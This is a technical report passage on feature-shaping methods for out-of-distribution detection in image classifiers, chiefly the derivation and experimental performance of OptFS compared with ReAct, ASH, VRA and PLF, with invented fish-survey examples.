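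ASH needs no statistics from the training data because it computes the percentile within each input, but it still needs a value for p. The best value for ASH-B was 65 on ImageNet, 95 on CIFAR-10 and 85 on CIFAR-100. For ASH-S, it was 90, 95 and 90 on the same datasets. SCALE also needs a value for p, and both methods fail on some other kinds of network.

### Why the best shape depends on the outliers

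ReAct shrinks the largest features and ASH-S magnifies them, yet both improve detection on the same network. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2025 theory that derives the shaping rule from an assumed distribution of outlier features.

Let Z be a feature, Z̃ its shaped version, and Y a label that is 0 for ID inputs and 1 for outliers. The theory allows the shaping to be random, so that the same Z can lead to different values of Z̃. It looks for the random rule that minimises

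L = −D + α [I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y)].

D measures how different the shaped features of ID inputs are from those of outliers. It is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, each of which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. The expression in brackets, called the information bottleneck, is low when Z̃ discards most of the detail in Z but keeps the information about whether the input is an outlier. The numbers α and β are weights, unrelated to the settings of VRA.

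Without the bottleneck, there may be no best rule. Suppose that ID and outlier features are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart, and that shaping multiplies each feature by W and adds noise with standard deviation 1. The divergence in either direction is then W²/(2(1 + W²)). It rises from 0.25 at W = 1 to 0.45 at W = 3 and approaches 0.5 without reaching it, so a larger W is always better.

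The general problem has no simple formula for its solution. Mondal and colleagues solve it numerically for one feature at a time, on the assumption that features are independent and that ID features follow a bell curve. The average shaped value then depends on what they assume about outliers:

| Assumed outlier features | Small features | Large features | Similar existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
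| Bell curve with a different mean | Shaped value rises with z | Level off if α is high, fall if α is low | ReAct (high α), OptFS (low α) |
| Laplace distribution, with heavier tails | Zero, followed by a jump | Level off or fall | VRA, ASH |
| Inverse Gaussian, concentrated away from the ID mean | Zero, followed by a rise | Level off if α is high, fall if α is low | VRA, ASH |

They also turned ImageNet images into artificial outliers by adding noise, and found that a higher α suited the noisier ones. This fits the explanation that clipping protects against noise.

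The match with existing rules is only qualitative. The assumed bell curve includes negative values, while ResNet features are never negative, and the theory leaves out the energy score that the real detectors use. The optimal rule was random in every simulation, but the practical detector uses only its average. A similar shape also does not show that the outliers ReAct handles well follow a bell curve. The rule's dependence on the outliers is the more reliable result, and VRA's formula shows it too, since changing q changes g.

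### A rule with seven settings

As nobody knows the outlier distribution in advance, Mondal and colleagues propose a flexible rule that can approximate all of these shapes. They call it PLF, for piecewise linear function, and it consists of three straight lines:

- y_start + (y₁ − y_start) · z/z₁ for 0 ≤ z < z₁,
- y_end + m₁(z − z₁) for z₁ ≤ z < z₂,
- y_end + m₁(z₂ − z₁) + m₂(z − z₂) for z ≥ z₂.

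The function can jump up from y₁ to y_end at z₁. The seven settings are y_start, y_end, the size of the jump, the slopes m₁ and m₂, and two numbers that fix z₁ and z₂ as quantiles of the ID features. Using quantiles makes it easier to search the same range for networks whose features differ in size.

The program uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the seven numbers, trying 100 candidate settings. For each candidate, it shapes the features of a tuning set containing ID images and outliers, and computes the AUROC. The first 80 candidates are random, and the program then proposes each of the last 20 using a fitted model of how the AUROC depends on the settings.

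On ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD, PLF averaged 89.0% AUROC over all five outlier datasets, compared with 88.7% for ASH, 87.8% for VRA, 87.2% for ReAct and 84.0% for the energy score. On CIFAR-100, PLF, VRA and ReAct were within 0.1 points of one another. These comparisons used OpenOOD's tuning outliers, which for ImageNet come from the same collection as one of the test sets.

An older benchmark in the same paper has a similar weakness. To tune PLF for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Mondal and colleagues used the CIFAR test images as ID data and a random subset of iSUN, a dataset of scenes, as outliers. iSUN is also one of the eight outlier datasets in the test. A flexible rule can benefit more from such overlap than a rigid one, so these results are weak evidence of how well PLF detects unfamiliar kinds of outliers.

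### Where the settings came from

The use of iSUN follows ODIN, a detector by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) that predates feature shaping. ODIN changes the maximum softmax probability in two ways. It divides all logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax, and it first shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability. With a high temperature and C classes, the score is approximately

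(1/C) · (1 + (highest logit − average logit)/T),

so it orders inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average. The pixel shift helps because it tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of outliers. Both T and ε need values, and Liang and colleagues chose them with real outliers.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried to remove that requirement in *Generalized ODIN*. Their network computes each logit as a quotient, h_c(x)/g(x), where the divisor g(x) is learned during training and replaces a fixed temperature. They choose the ε that gives ID validation images the highest average score. The method therefore needs no outliers, but it is not a post-hoc detector because the network must be trained with the new last layer. The rule for ε also assumes that the shift that raises ID scores most will raise outlier scores less, which cannot be checked using ID images alone.

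Sun and colleagues tuned ReAct on artificial outliers instead. They generated noise images, drawing every pixel from a Gaussian distribution, and compared seven percentiles by their FPR95 on these images. The 90th did best, as it did on the real outliers in the table above. They also checked that noise produces irregular, right-skewed features like those of real outliers, which gives some reason to expect the choice to carry over to real outliers. Noise images were also used to tune VRA for ImageNet.

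A detector tuned this way is ID-only in this report's terms, because no real outliers are involved. However, the strength of the noise must also be chosen. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that earlier papers do not discuss how to choose it, although it affects results considerably. They also call noise images the only previous attempt to tune detectors without an outlier dataset, but this overlooks *Generalized ODIN*.

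### What happens when the tuning set changes

In the same tuning study, Mondal and colleagues tested how much the choice of outlier dataset matters. They tuned several leading detectors on two networks, a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18, using a different one of OpenOOD's outlier datasets each time. They then measured each detector's FPR95 on each test dataset and reported the mean and standard deviation over the tuning sets. For some detectors and test sets, FPR95 varied enough to change which detector came out ahead.

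The paper shows this spread only as error bars. Part of it may be chance, because the search for settings starts from random candidates. The common tuning sets the paper lists are also OpenOOD test sets: Tiny ImageNet, MNIST and SVHN for the CIFAR datasets, and iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and NINCO for ImageNet. A detector tuned on MNIST has an advantage when the test outliers are also handwritten digits.

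The paper's figures for two kinds of artificial tuning outlier, noise images and adversarial images, do indicate how large such effects can be. Adversarial images are ID pictures with small pixel changes that increase the classifier's error. The AUROC figures below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The KNN detector scores an input by the distance from its features to the k-th nearest training features, and k is its only setting.

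| Detector | iNaturalist, tuned on noise | iNaturalist, tuned on adversarial images | Textures, tuned on noise | Textures, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 96.1% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 89.7% |
| ASH-B | 95.6% | 96.9% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| VRA | 92.3% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| PLF | 93.7% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 90.2% |
| KNN | 63.8% | 86.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% |

On Textures, VRA is the best of the five rules when tuned on noise and the worst when tuned on adversarial images. On iNaturalist, the best rule changes from ReAct to ASH-B. These are single runs, so small differences may be due to chance, but the ten-point change in VRA's AUROC is larger than most gains that papers report for a new shaping rule.

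A detector with more settings can adapt more closely to the wrong outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and MNIST as the test outliers, PLF scored 51.8% when tuned on noise, hardly better than chance, and 76.6% when tuned on adversarial images. KNN, which has a single setting, scored 83.0% both times, but this stability isn't guaranteed, since its score on iNaturalist changed by more than 22 points.

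Results can differ even with the same tuning set. With OpenOOD's tuning images and a ResNet-50, PLF's AUROC on near-OOD images for ImageNet is 78.2% in the framework paper and 76.8% in the tuning study. The papers search different ranges of settings, which may explain the difference.

A published ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector for the river survey, unless the outliers used for tuning happen to resemble the unknown fish. Mondal and colleagues instead use SHOT to tune on held-out training classes, while OptFS avoids such a search.

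## Deriving a shaping function from in-distribution samples alone

OptFS computes its multipliers with a formula instead of searching for good settings. Zhao and colleagues first work out which multipliers would be best if outliers were available. They then drop the outliers from the problem and solve the rest using only an average over in-distribution inputs.

### The maximum logit, sorted by feature value

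Take an input with features z₁, …, z_M, and let w be the weight vector of the class with the largest logit. Leaving out that class's constant, the maximum logit is

ℓ_max = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

Shaping multiplies each feature z_i by θ(z_i), so each term becomes θ(z_i)w_i z_i, assuming the same class still has the largest logit after shaping.

The multiplier depends only on a feature's value, so features with the same value share a multiplier, and one can add up their terms first. Since two features rarely have exactly the same value, Zhao and colleagues divide the range from the 0.1 to the 99.9 percentile of all training-set features into K = 100 intervals of equal width. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the limits are 0 and 3.88, so each interval is about 0.039 wide. The largest feature is 20.65, and if the range extended that far, about 80 of the 100 intervals would hold only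 the top 0.1% of the features.

The impact of interval k is the part of the maximum logit that comes from features in that interval:

I_k(z) = sum of w_i z_i over all features z_i in interval k.

The K impacts form the impact vector I(z). Suppose there are only three intervals, from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, and an input has the features (0.5, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4) with weights (−0.8, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The first interval contributes −0.4, the second 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 and the third 1.2. The impact vector is (−0.4, 2.0, 1.2), and its entries add up to the maximum logit, 2.8.

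If every feature in interval k has the same multiplier θ_k, the maximum logit after shaping is the dot product

θ · I(z) = θ₁I₁(z) + θ₂I₂(z) + … + θ_K I_K(z).

Choosing a shaping function now means choosing 100 numbers, and the score is linear in them. Features outside the range belong to no interval, so the sum omits them, as if they had been set to zero.

### The best multipliers when outliers are available

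Zhao and colleagues start from a general goal, to find the shaping function with the best expected performance on a measure such as AUROC. They then replace that measure with a simpler one, the difference between the average maximum logit of ID inputs and that of outliers. Let a be the mean impact vector of ID inputs and b that of outliers. The difference is θ · a − θ · b, and the problem becomes

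maximise θ · (a − b) subject to ‖θ‖ = √K,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Without the constraint there would be no best θ, because doubling every multiplier doubles the difference. Doubling them doesn't improve detection, since the order of the scores stays the same. Zhao and colleagues fix the length of θ at √K because that is the length of (1, 1, …, 1), which applies no shaping.

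The exact length hardly matters for the maximum logit, because scaling all the multipliers can change the order of the scores only through the last layer's bias terms. It matters more for the energy score. An input with logits (3, 3, 3) has an energy score of 4.10, slightly higher than the 4.04 for logits (4, 0, 0). If shaping doubles all the logits, the scores become 7.10 and 8.00, and the order reverses. Multiplying the logits by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature in ODIN.

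The solution follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, with equality when they point in the same direction. The best θ therefore points in the direction of a − b:

θ = √K (a − b)/‖a − b‖.

With ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist as outliers, this solution is similar in shape to ReAct, BFAct and a version of VRA without the upward shift. It differs from VRA mainly by multiplying low features by a negative number instead of setting them to zero.

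### Dropping the outlier term

In practice b is unknown. Zhao and colleagues argue that one can leave it out, and they consider two kinds of outlier. Hard outliers resemble ID inputs, so their features are probably similar too, and b points in nearly the same direction as a. Easy outliers look very different, and their maximum logits tend to be low, so b is short compared with a. In both cases, they conclude, the part of b at right angles to a is small. The problem then reduces to

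maximise θ · a subject to ‖θ‖ = √K.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, θ · a ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖a‖ = √K ‖a‖, with equality when θ is a positive multiple of a. The solution is

θ* = √K a/‖a‖.

This is the closed-form solution, based solely on ID data, that Zhao and colleagues announce in their abstract.

Dropping the outlier density would not work for every shaping rule. *VRA* (2023) also widens the difference between two means, but without that density its optimal function only adds the same constant to every feature. This is because VRA's objective compares average feature values, and ID data alone provide no basis for treating one value differently from another. OptFS's objective also includes the weights of the winning class, so ID data can be used to identify which feature values support the network's predictions.

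### An example with three intervals

Suppose three photographs of known fish have the impact vectors (−1, 5, 1), (−2, 3, 3) and (0, 4, 2), for the same three intervals as above. Their mean is a = (−1, 4, 2), and its length is √(1 + 16 + 4) = √21 ≈ 4.58. The formula gives

θ* = √3/√21 × (−1, 4, 2) ≈ (−0.38, 1.51, 0.76).

The multiplier is constant within each interval, so the shaped feature is linear in z there: −0.38z from 0 to 1, 1.51z from 1 to 2 and 0.76z from 2 to 3. It jumps at the boundaries, for example from about 3.02 just below z = 2 to 1.51 at z = 2. Shaping changes the input's features from (0.5, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4) to (−0.19, 1.81, 2.42, 1.81) and raises its maximum logit from 2.8 to 4.1.

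The table adds two invented photographs of unknown fish.

| Photograph | Impact vector | Maximum logit before shaping | Maximum logit after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fish 1 | (−1, 5, 1) | 5 | 8.69 |
| Known fish 2 | (−2, 3, 3) | 4 | 7.56 |
| Known fish 3 | (0, 4, 2) | 6 | 7.56 |
| Unknown fish A | (0, 2, 3) | 5 | 5.29 |
| Unknown fish B | (0, 6, 0) | 6 | 9.07 |

Before shaping, fish A's score is in the middle of the known fish's scores. After shaping, fish A scores lowest, because less of its logit comes from the middle interval than is usual for known fish. Shaping makes fish B harder to detect, because its logit comes entirely from the interval with the largest multiplier.

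### Why low features can change sign

A multiplier is negative when the corresponding entry of a is negative. For positive features, this happens if the winning class mostly has negative weights on features in that interval. The negative multiplier makes the interval's negative impact positive, so after shaping, no interval lowers the average ID score.

Zhao and colleagues examined this in a ResNet-50. Features below 0.5 often had negative weights, and these weights were on average more negative for ImageNet images than for iNaturalist outliers. Changing the sign therefore raised the maximum logit more for ID images. This is plausibly because a class is unlikely to have the highest logit when features with negative weights for it are large. In a clear picture of a goldfish, for example, the features with strongly negative weights for the goldfish class should be low. An unfamiliar picture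 may not follow this pattern as closely.

However, the formula for θ* uses only the ID half of that comparison. It would change the sign in the same way even if the weights were equally or more negative for outliers. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the shape may differ for other networks and datasets.

### Fitting and using the detector

To fit OptFS to a trained network:

1. Run the ID training images through the network and record their features.
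2. Take the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles of all feature values and divide the range between them into 100 equal intervals.
3. For each image, find the class with the largest logit and use its weights to compute the impact vector.
4. Average the impact vectors to get a.
5. Multiply a by √100/‖a‖ to get the 100 multipliers.

To score a new input, the detector multiplies each feature by the multiplier for its interval, passes the result through the last layer and computes the score. Zhao and colleagues derive the multipliers for the maximum logit but also use them with the energy score.

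The images need no labels, because step 3 uses the class the network predicts, whether or not it is correct. They can also be the network's training images. If training makes their impacts larger by a common factor, that factor cancels in a/‖a‖. Only the threshold requires ID images that were not used in training.

The method still has three settings, the number of intervals and the two percentiles. Zhao and colleagues used the same values for every network and dataset, so the person running the river survey would not need to tune them.

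The procedure does not require features to be positive. This matters for newer networks, since Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, and eight of them can produce negative features. Negative values break the ratio s₁/s₂ that SCALE and ASH-S use, because the sum of the features can then be close to zero or negative. OptFS handles negative values by including intervals below zero.

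### When the outlier term makes no difference

Without b, the problem contains no comparison with outliers, so its objective rewards a multiplier for raising ID scores even if the multiplier raises outlier scores just as much. Whether θ* separates ID samples from outliers therefore depends on b.

If b = λa for some number λ below 1, then a − b = (1 − λ)a, which is a positive multiple of a. Dropping b therefore gives the same solution θ* as using outlier data would. OptFS relies on this condition, which means that each range of feature values contributes the same share of the average maximum logit for outliers as for ID inputs, but the total is smaller for outliers. For example, the condition holds if outliers have the same feature values as ID inputs, but the winning class's weights on those features are all smaller by the same factor.

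The condition b = λa follows directly from the two optimisation problems. It differs from the bell curve that Mondal and colleagues associate with OptFS. Their simulations with bell-curve outliers could also make small features negative, but this is only a resemblance between curves.

If λ is greater than 1, a − b points in the opposite direction to a. The true optimum is then −θ*, and OptFS gives outliers a higher average score than ID inputs. If λ equals 1, the two average scores are equal for every choice of multipliers.

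The argument about easy outliers rules out λ > 1 by assuming that very unfamiliar inputs have low maximum logits, which need not be true. When an input is scaled up as in the theorem by Hein and colleagues, the maximum logit can grow without limit, which would make b much longer than a. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, a type of classifier not used in this literature. For such a network b would be short, because its logits are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training points and approach zero far from all of them.

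This counterexample has limited force because real images cannot be scaled up indefinitely. OptFS also discards features above the 99.9th percentile, so a feature that keeps growing eventually drops out of the score. Outliers with large features below that cutoff could still make λ greater than 1, but λ was below 1 for all eight outlier datasets that Zhao and colleagues measured on ResNet-50.

### Hard outliers are the weaker case

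Real outliers will not satisfy b = λa exactly. In general, b = λa + c, where c is at right angles to a. If λ is below 1, the angle φ between θ* and the true optimum satisfies

tan φ = ‖c‖/((1 − λ)‖a‖),

and θ* achieves a fraction cos φ of the largest possible difference between the average scores.

Zhao and colleagues argue that c is small, but the formula requires c to be small compared with (1 − λ)‖a‖, which shrinks as outliers become more like ID inputs. The following invented cases show how much this matters.

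| Length of b relative to a | Angle between a and b | Angle between θ* and the true optimum | Share of the largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60° | 5° | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 10° | 10° | 98.6% |
| 0.9 | 10° | 54° | 59% |
| 1.1 | 10° | 114° | −40% |

In the first row b points in a very different direction from a, but b is so short that its direction hardly matters. The argument for easy outliers therefore works well, provided that their logits are low. In the third row b points in nearly the same direction as a, as the argument for hard outliers requires, yet θ* achieves only 59% of the possible difference. When a and b are almost equal, a − b consists largely of the small difference between their directions, which OptFS leaves out. In the last row outliers score higher on average than ID inputs.

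Even the best multipliers produce only a small difference when a and b are almost equal, so the loss in the third row is large relative to that difference but small in absolute terms. OptFS may still detect such outliers about as well as any rule of this form can, but similar directions alone do not justify dropping b.

The theory behind SCALE makes another plausible assumption about outlier features, that their mean divided by their standard deviation is lower than that of ID features. Guglielmo and Masana checked this on OpenOOD's four main combinations of dataset and network and found the opposite in three.

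### A difference in means is not AUROC

Even with the correct b, the optimisation problem considers only average scores. Mondal and colleagues point out that it separates the means of the two distributions and not the distributions themselves. AUROC also depends on how much the scores vary. If both groups of scores follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(difference in means/√(ID variance + outlier variance)),

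where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The same problem arises in medicine when researchers combine several measurements into one test for a disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data*, simulate a measurement that averages 0 in healthy people and 1.6 in patients, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.4. Its AUROC is 82.4%, but doubling both standard deviations would lower it to 67.9%.

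For several measurements, Yang and colleagues use a result by Su and Liu. If the measurements follow multivariate bell curves, the weights that maximise AUROC are proportional to the inverse of the two groups' summed covariance matrices, multiplied by the difference in means. A covariance matrix records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. Applied to impact vectors, with covariance matrices Σ_a for ID inputs and Σ_b for outliers, the best multipliers are proportional to

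(Σ_a + Σ_b)⁻¹(a − b).

This agrees with the solution for the difference in means if, for example, all impacts vary equally and independently. Otherwise, the best rule gives less weight to intervals whose impacts vary a lot.

The example with three intervals shows the size of the effect. We keep a = (−1, 4, 2) and set b = a/2, so that dropping b is harmless. We assume the impacts are independent, with standard deviations of 0.5, 2 and 0.5 in both groups.

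| Multipliers proportional to | AUROC |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), no shaping | 79.8% |
| (−1, 4, 2), OptFS | 82.1% |
| (−1, 0.25, 2), the best rule | 95.8% |

OptFS gives the middle interval the largest multiplier because that interval has the largest average impact, but its impact is also the least reliable. The shaping increases the difference in means by 59% but improves AUROC by only about two points. OptFS can also lower AUROC, as it does from 84.1% to 78.6% when a = (1, 1, 4), b = a/2 and the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.

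In-distribution samples could supply part of the missing information, since they suffice to estimate Σ_a. Multipliers proportional to Σ_a⁻¹a would be best in both examples, but they would still depend on the assumptions about outliers that Σ_b is a multiple of Σ_a and that b is a multiple of a with λ below 1. If real or artificial outliers are available, Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the difference in means with the log loss or hinge loss, two standard objectives for training classifiers, which depend on individual scores and not just on their averages.

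### The effect of equal-width intervals

The choice of intervals affects the result because the constraint on ‖θ‖ treats all intervals alike, however many features they contain. Suppose one splits the middle interval in the example into two halves, each with an average impact of 2. The vector a becomes (−1, 2, 2, 2), and the formula gives θ* ≈ (−0.55, 1.11, 1.11, 1.11). The middle features now have the same multiplier as the high ones, instead of twice as large a multiplier, although the data are the same.

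Keeping the widths equal avoids such arbitrary splits, but it is still a choice with consequences. For narrow intervals of equal width, the formula amounts to

θ*(z) ∝ p(z) · z · w̄(z),

where p(z) is the density of feature values among ID inputs and w̄(z) is the average weight of the winning class on features with value z. The factor p(z) makes the multiplier small wherever ID features are rare. On ResNet-50, only 0.9% of features lie between 2.28 and 3.88, but this stretch takes up about 41 of the 100 intervals, so their multipliers are likely to be low.

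Zhao and colleagues give another explanation for the decline at high values. ID inputs tend to have larger weights on high-valued features, but outliers tend to have more of these features, so the features are less useful for telling the two apart. This explains the decline in the solution that uses outliers, but it cannot explain the decline in θ*, because the formula for θ* contains no outliers.

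If each interval held the same number of features, p(z) would drop out and the multiplier would be proportional to z · w̄(z). It would then probably be largest for the highest features, which ReAct shrinks. Using equal widths therefore reproduces some of what outlier data would have contributed. This choice requires no outliers, but the ID data do not determine it either.

### One winning class and one rule for all features

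The derivation assumes that shaping does not change which class has the largest logit. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet training images. Shaping changed the winning class for 6.8% of them on ResNet-50 and for 2.8% on average across eight networks. They also tried a version without the assumption, which alternates between fitting the multipliers and updating the winning classes. After ten rounds, its detection results were almost the same as the simple formula's.

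The 10,000 images were all ID, and shaping may change the winning class more often for outliers. When the winning class changes, the actual maximum logit is higher than the derivation predicts, because the new class's logit exceeds the old one's. If this happens mostly to outliers, the real difference between the groups is smaller than predicted.

OptFS also applies the same rule to all features. A value of 1.5 gets the same multiplier whether it is typical of that feature or unusually high for it. The same algebra would allow separate multipliers for each feature, but ResNet-50 would then need 204,800 of them instead of 100, each estimated from far fewer values.

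Zhao and colleagues regard a related restriction as the core limitation of their framework. The multiplier for a feature cannot depend on the other features of the same input, so the framework excludes ASH and SCALE. They leave finding an optimal rule that uses the other features to future work, and expect that rule to be fairly simple too.

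## How the closed-form method performed in its authors' experiments

OptFS leaves out b, the mean impact vector of the outliers, so its performance depends on the value of b for real outliers. Zhao and colleagues measured b for eight outlier datasets, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then compared OptFS with other detectors on eight ImageNet networks and on smaller networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

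### Measuring the dropped term

For each outlier dataset, they reported the ratio of lengths r = ‖b‖/‖a‖ and the cosine of the angle ψ between a and b. They also solved the full problem, estimating b from the same dataset they tested on, and compared the solution's AUROC with that of the ID-only formula. Both versions used the maximum logit as the score.

In terms of r and ψ, the formula for the angle φ between the two solutions becomes

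tan φ = r sin ψ/(1 − r cos ψ).

The table adds this angle to their measurements.

| Outlier dataset | r | cos ψ | φ | AUROC with outliers | AUROC of OptFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.42 | 0.84 | 19° | 99.32% | 99.34% |
| iNaturalist | 0.48 | 0.97 | 12° | 96.53% | 96.63% |
| Textures | 0.51 | 0.96 | 16° | 95.82% | 95.48% |
| SUN | 0.55 | 0.98 | 13° | 92.90% | 92.84% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.56 | 0.98 | 14° | 92.31% | 92.54% |
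| Places | 0.59 | 0.99 | 11° | 90.06% | 90.15% |
| Species | 0.72 | 0.99 | 19° | 78.69% | 78.59% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.91 | 0.99 | 52° | 70.19% | 59.33% |

SUN, like Places, is a collection of scenes, and Species consists of photographs of living things from the iNaturalist website.

On seven of the eight datasets, leaving out b changed AUROC by less than half a point. MNIST shows why the argument for easy outliers works. The angle between a and b is 33° there, the largest for any dataset, but b is less than half as long as a, so leaving it out rotates the solution by only 19°.

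On four datasets, OptFS did slightly better than the multipliers fitted to the outliers in those datasets. This is possible because the full problem maximises the difference between average scores, not AUROC.

ImageNet-O is the exception. Its b is about 8° from a, as the argument for hard outliers requires, but is also almost as long. OptFS therefore achieves only about 61% of the largest possible difference between the average scores, and its AUROC is nearly 11 points lower than with outliers.

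The 52° angle for ImageNet-O is uncertain because r and cos ψ are rounded to two decimal places. The true angle could be anywhere from 42° to 58°, whereas the range for iNaturalist is 11° to 13°. Even 42° is large, but one dataset is not enough to show how quickly AUROC falls as the angle grows.

### How ImageNet-O was selected

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected ImageNet-O to fool classifiers. They started from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection, and deleted the images that belong to ImageNet-1K. They kept the remaining images that a ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which has no class in ImageNet-1K, although the triceratops does.

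This selection explains why b is so long. The network is usually confident when one logit is much larger than the others, so outliers chosen because the network confidently misclassified them tend to have a high maximum logit. On the ResNet-50 that Zhao and colleagues tested, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 28.6% on ImageNet-O, far below chance, and the energy score had 41.9%. OptFS reached 59.3%, VRA 60.8% and ASH-S 67.5%.

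The images are less deceptive for kinds of network that Hendrycks and colleagues did not use to select them. The maximum softmax probability scored 58.8% on a vision transformer and 65.8% on an MLP-Mixer, both described below. These scores are still low, which fits what Hendrycks and colleagues had found, that the images also fool other networks.

Multipliers fitted with ImageNet-O's own images reached 70.2% on ImageNet-O, compared with 60.0% for those fitted with iNaturalist images and at most 60.9% for those fitted with noise images. The 70.2% may partly reflect quirks of ImageNet-O, since both the fitting and the test used it.

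On ImageNet-O, OptFS had an FPR95 of 97.8% with ResNet-50. A detector can do much better with other features. Rozumnyi and colleagues report an FPR95 of 18.0% and an AUROC of 95.8% for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, the best results among their 21 detectors.

The 18.0% may be close to the lowest possible value, because even a perfect detector should accept most ImageNet-O images that show an ImageNet-1K class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several outlier datasets and found such a class in 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O. For example, ImageNet-O draws on a collection that has a class for pickles, which overlaps with the ImageNet-1K class for cucumbers.

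ImageNet-O is relevant to the river survey, even though its images were selected to fool a network and most unknown fish would not be. A detector is most useful for the fish that the classifier confidently mislabels, and dropping b is least justified for those fish.

### Putting outliers back into the formula

Zhao and colleagues also fitted the multipliers with a single set of outliers and tested them on all eight datasets. One version used iNaturalist. Two others used 50,000 noise images of 32 by 32 pixels, with values drawn either uniformly from 0 to 255 or from a normal distribution with mean 127.5 and standard deviation 255. About 62% of the values from the normal distribution fall outside the allowed range, so clipping sets them to 0 or 255.

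These are the averages over all eight ImageNet networks and all eight outlier datasets:

| Multipliers fitted with | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID data only | Maximum logit | 65.53% | 83.23% |
| ID data only | Energy | 67.64% | 83.00% |
| ID data only, winning classes updated | Maximum logit | 65.56% | 83.22% |
| ID data and iNaturalist | Maximum logit | 69.53% | 82.82% |
| ID data and bell-curve noise | Maximum logit | 67.98% | 82.99% |
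| ID data and uniform noise | Maximum logit | 68.18% | 82.83% |

The third row drops the assumption that shaping leaves the winning class unchanged.

Adding outliers did not help on average, even though iNaturalist is one of the test datasets. In these versions, outliers can only improve the estimate of b, and a better estimate does not always raise AUROC. Outlier data may therefore still be useful for choosing a shaping rule.

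On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, adding iNaturalist images to the fitting lowered the AUROC on iNaturalist itself from 89.9% to 88.0%. On MLP-Mixer-B, it raised the AUROC from 82.4% to 84.8%, still below the 89.5% that the maximum logit scored without any shaping.

The optimisation can set every multiplier to 1, which is the same as no shaping except that the few features outside the limits are dropped. Yet on MLP-Mixer-B, the solution fitted to the correct outliers was almost five points worse than no shaping. Missing outlier data cannot explain this. The likely cause is the objective, although dropping the extreme features may also have contributed.

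### Intervals and limits

On ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues found that most of the improvement comes with ten intervals or fewer. They conclude that the best shaping function has a simple form, like the two- or three-piece functions in ReAct and VRA.

The largest improvement came from going from no shaping to a single interval. With one interval, the formula has only one multiplier, and the constraint on its length sets it to 1, so the detector only drops features outside the limits. On ResNet-50, it drops only features above 3.88, about two of the 2,048 in a typical ID image. A large part of the improvement on this network therefore comes from ignoring a few very large features, which requires no estimate of a.

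Yet OptFS also works without the limits. Zhao and colleagues tried eight pairs of percentiles on ResNet-50, always with the maximum logit as the score:

| Lower and upper percentile | Range of feature values | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0 to 20.65 | 42.42% | 87.90% |
| 0.01 and 99.99 | 0 to 5.64 | 42.22% | 87.97% |
| 0.05 and 99.95 | 0 to 4.40 | 41.97% | 88.04% |
| 0.1 and 99.9 (default) | 0 to 3.88 | 41.82% | 88.11% |
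| 0.5 and 99.5 | 0 to 2.74 | 41.01% | 88.44% |
| 1 and 99 | 0 to 2.28 | 41.00% | 88.50% |
| 5 and 95 | 0.03 to 1.35 | 47.85% | 86.41% |
| 10 and 90 | 0.06 to 1.01 | 57.45% | 83.60% |

In the first row, no feature is outside the limits, but the result is nearly the same as with the default. The two findings are consistent if the formula's small multipliers for rare, large features have much the same effect as dropping or clipping those features.

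Zhao and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to the limits. This is true as long as the limits exclude no more than 1% of the features at each end. With the 10th and 90th percentiles, FPR95 is 57.45%, not much better than the 61.56% for the maximum logit without shaping. The 90th percentile was the best choice for ReAct, but ReAct clips larger features instead of discarding them.

Using the 1st and 99th percentiles as limits would have given slightly better results than the default on both metrics, which suggests that the authors did not choose the default based on its results on this benchmark.

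### Eight networks trained on ImageNet

The main comparison covers eight networks from three families. Two are convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNet-v2. Four are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information from different patches using weights that depend on the picture. These are ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-16, two sizes of the original design, and Swin-S and Swin-B, two sizes of a later variant. The last two, MLP-Mixer-B and MLP-Mixer-L, also cut the picture into patches but combine them with ordinary fully connected layers.

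Zhao and colleagues fitted OptFS to each network separately using ImageNet training data. They ran the other shaping rules with the energy score and the settings from each rule's original paper. For VRA, they used the version without the upward shift.

The first three columns of figures give the AUROC on one network from each family, averaged over the eight outlier datasets. The last two give averages over all eight networks.

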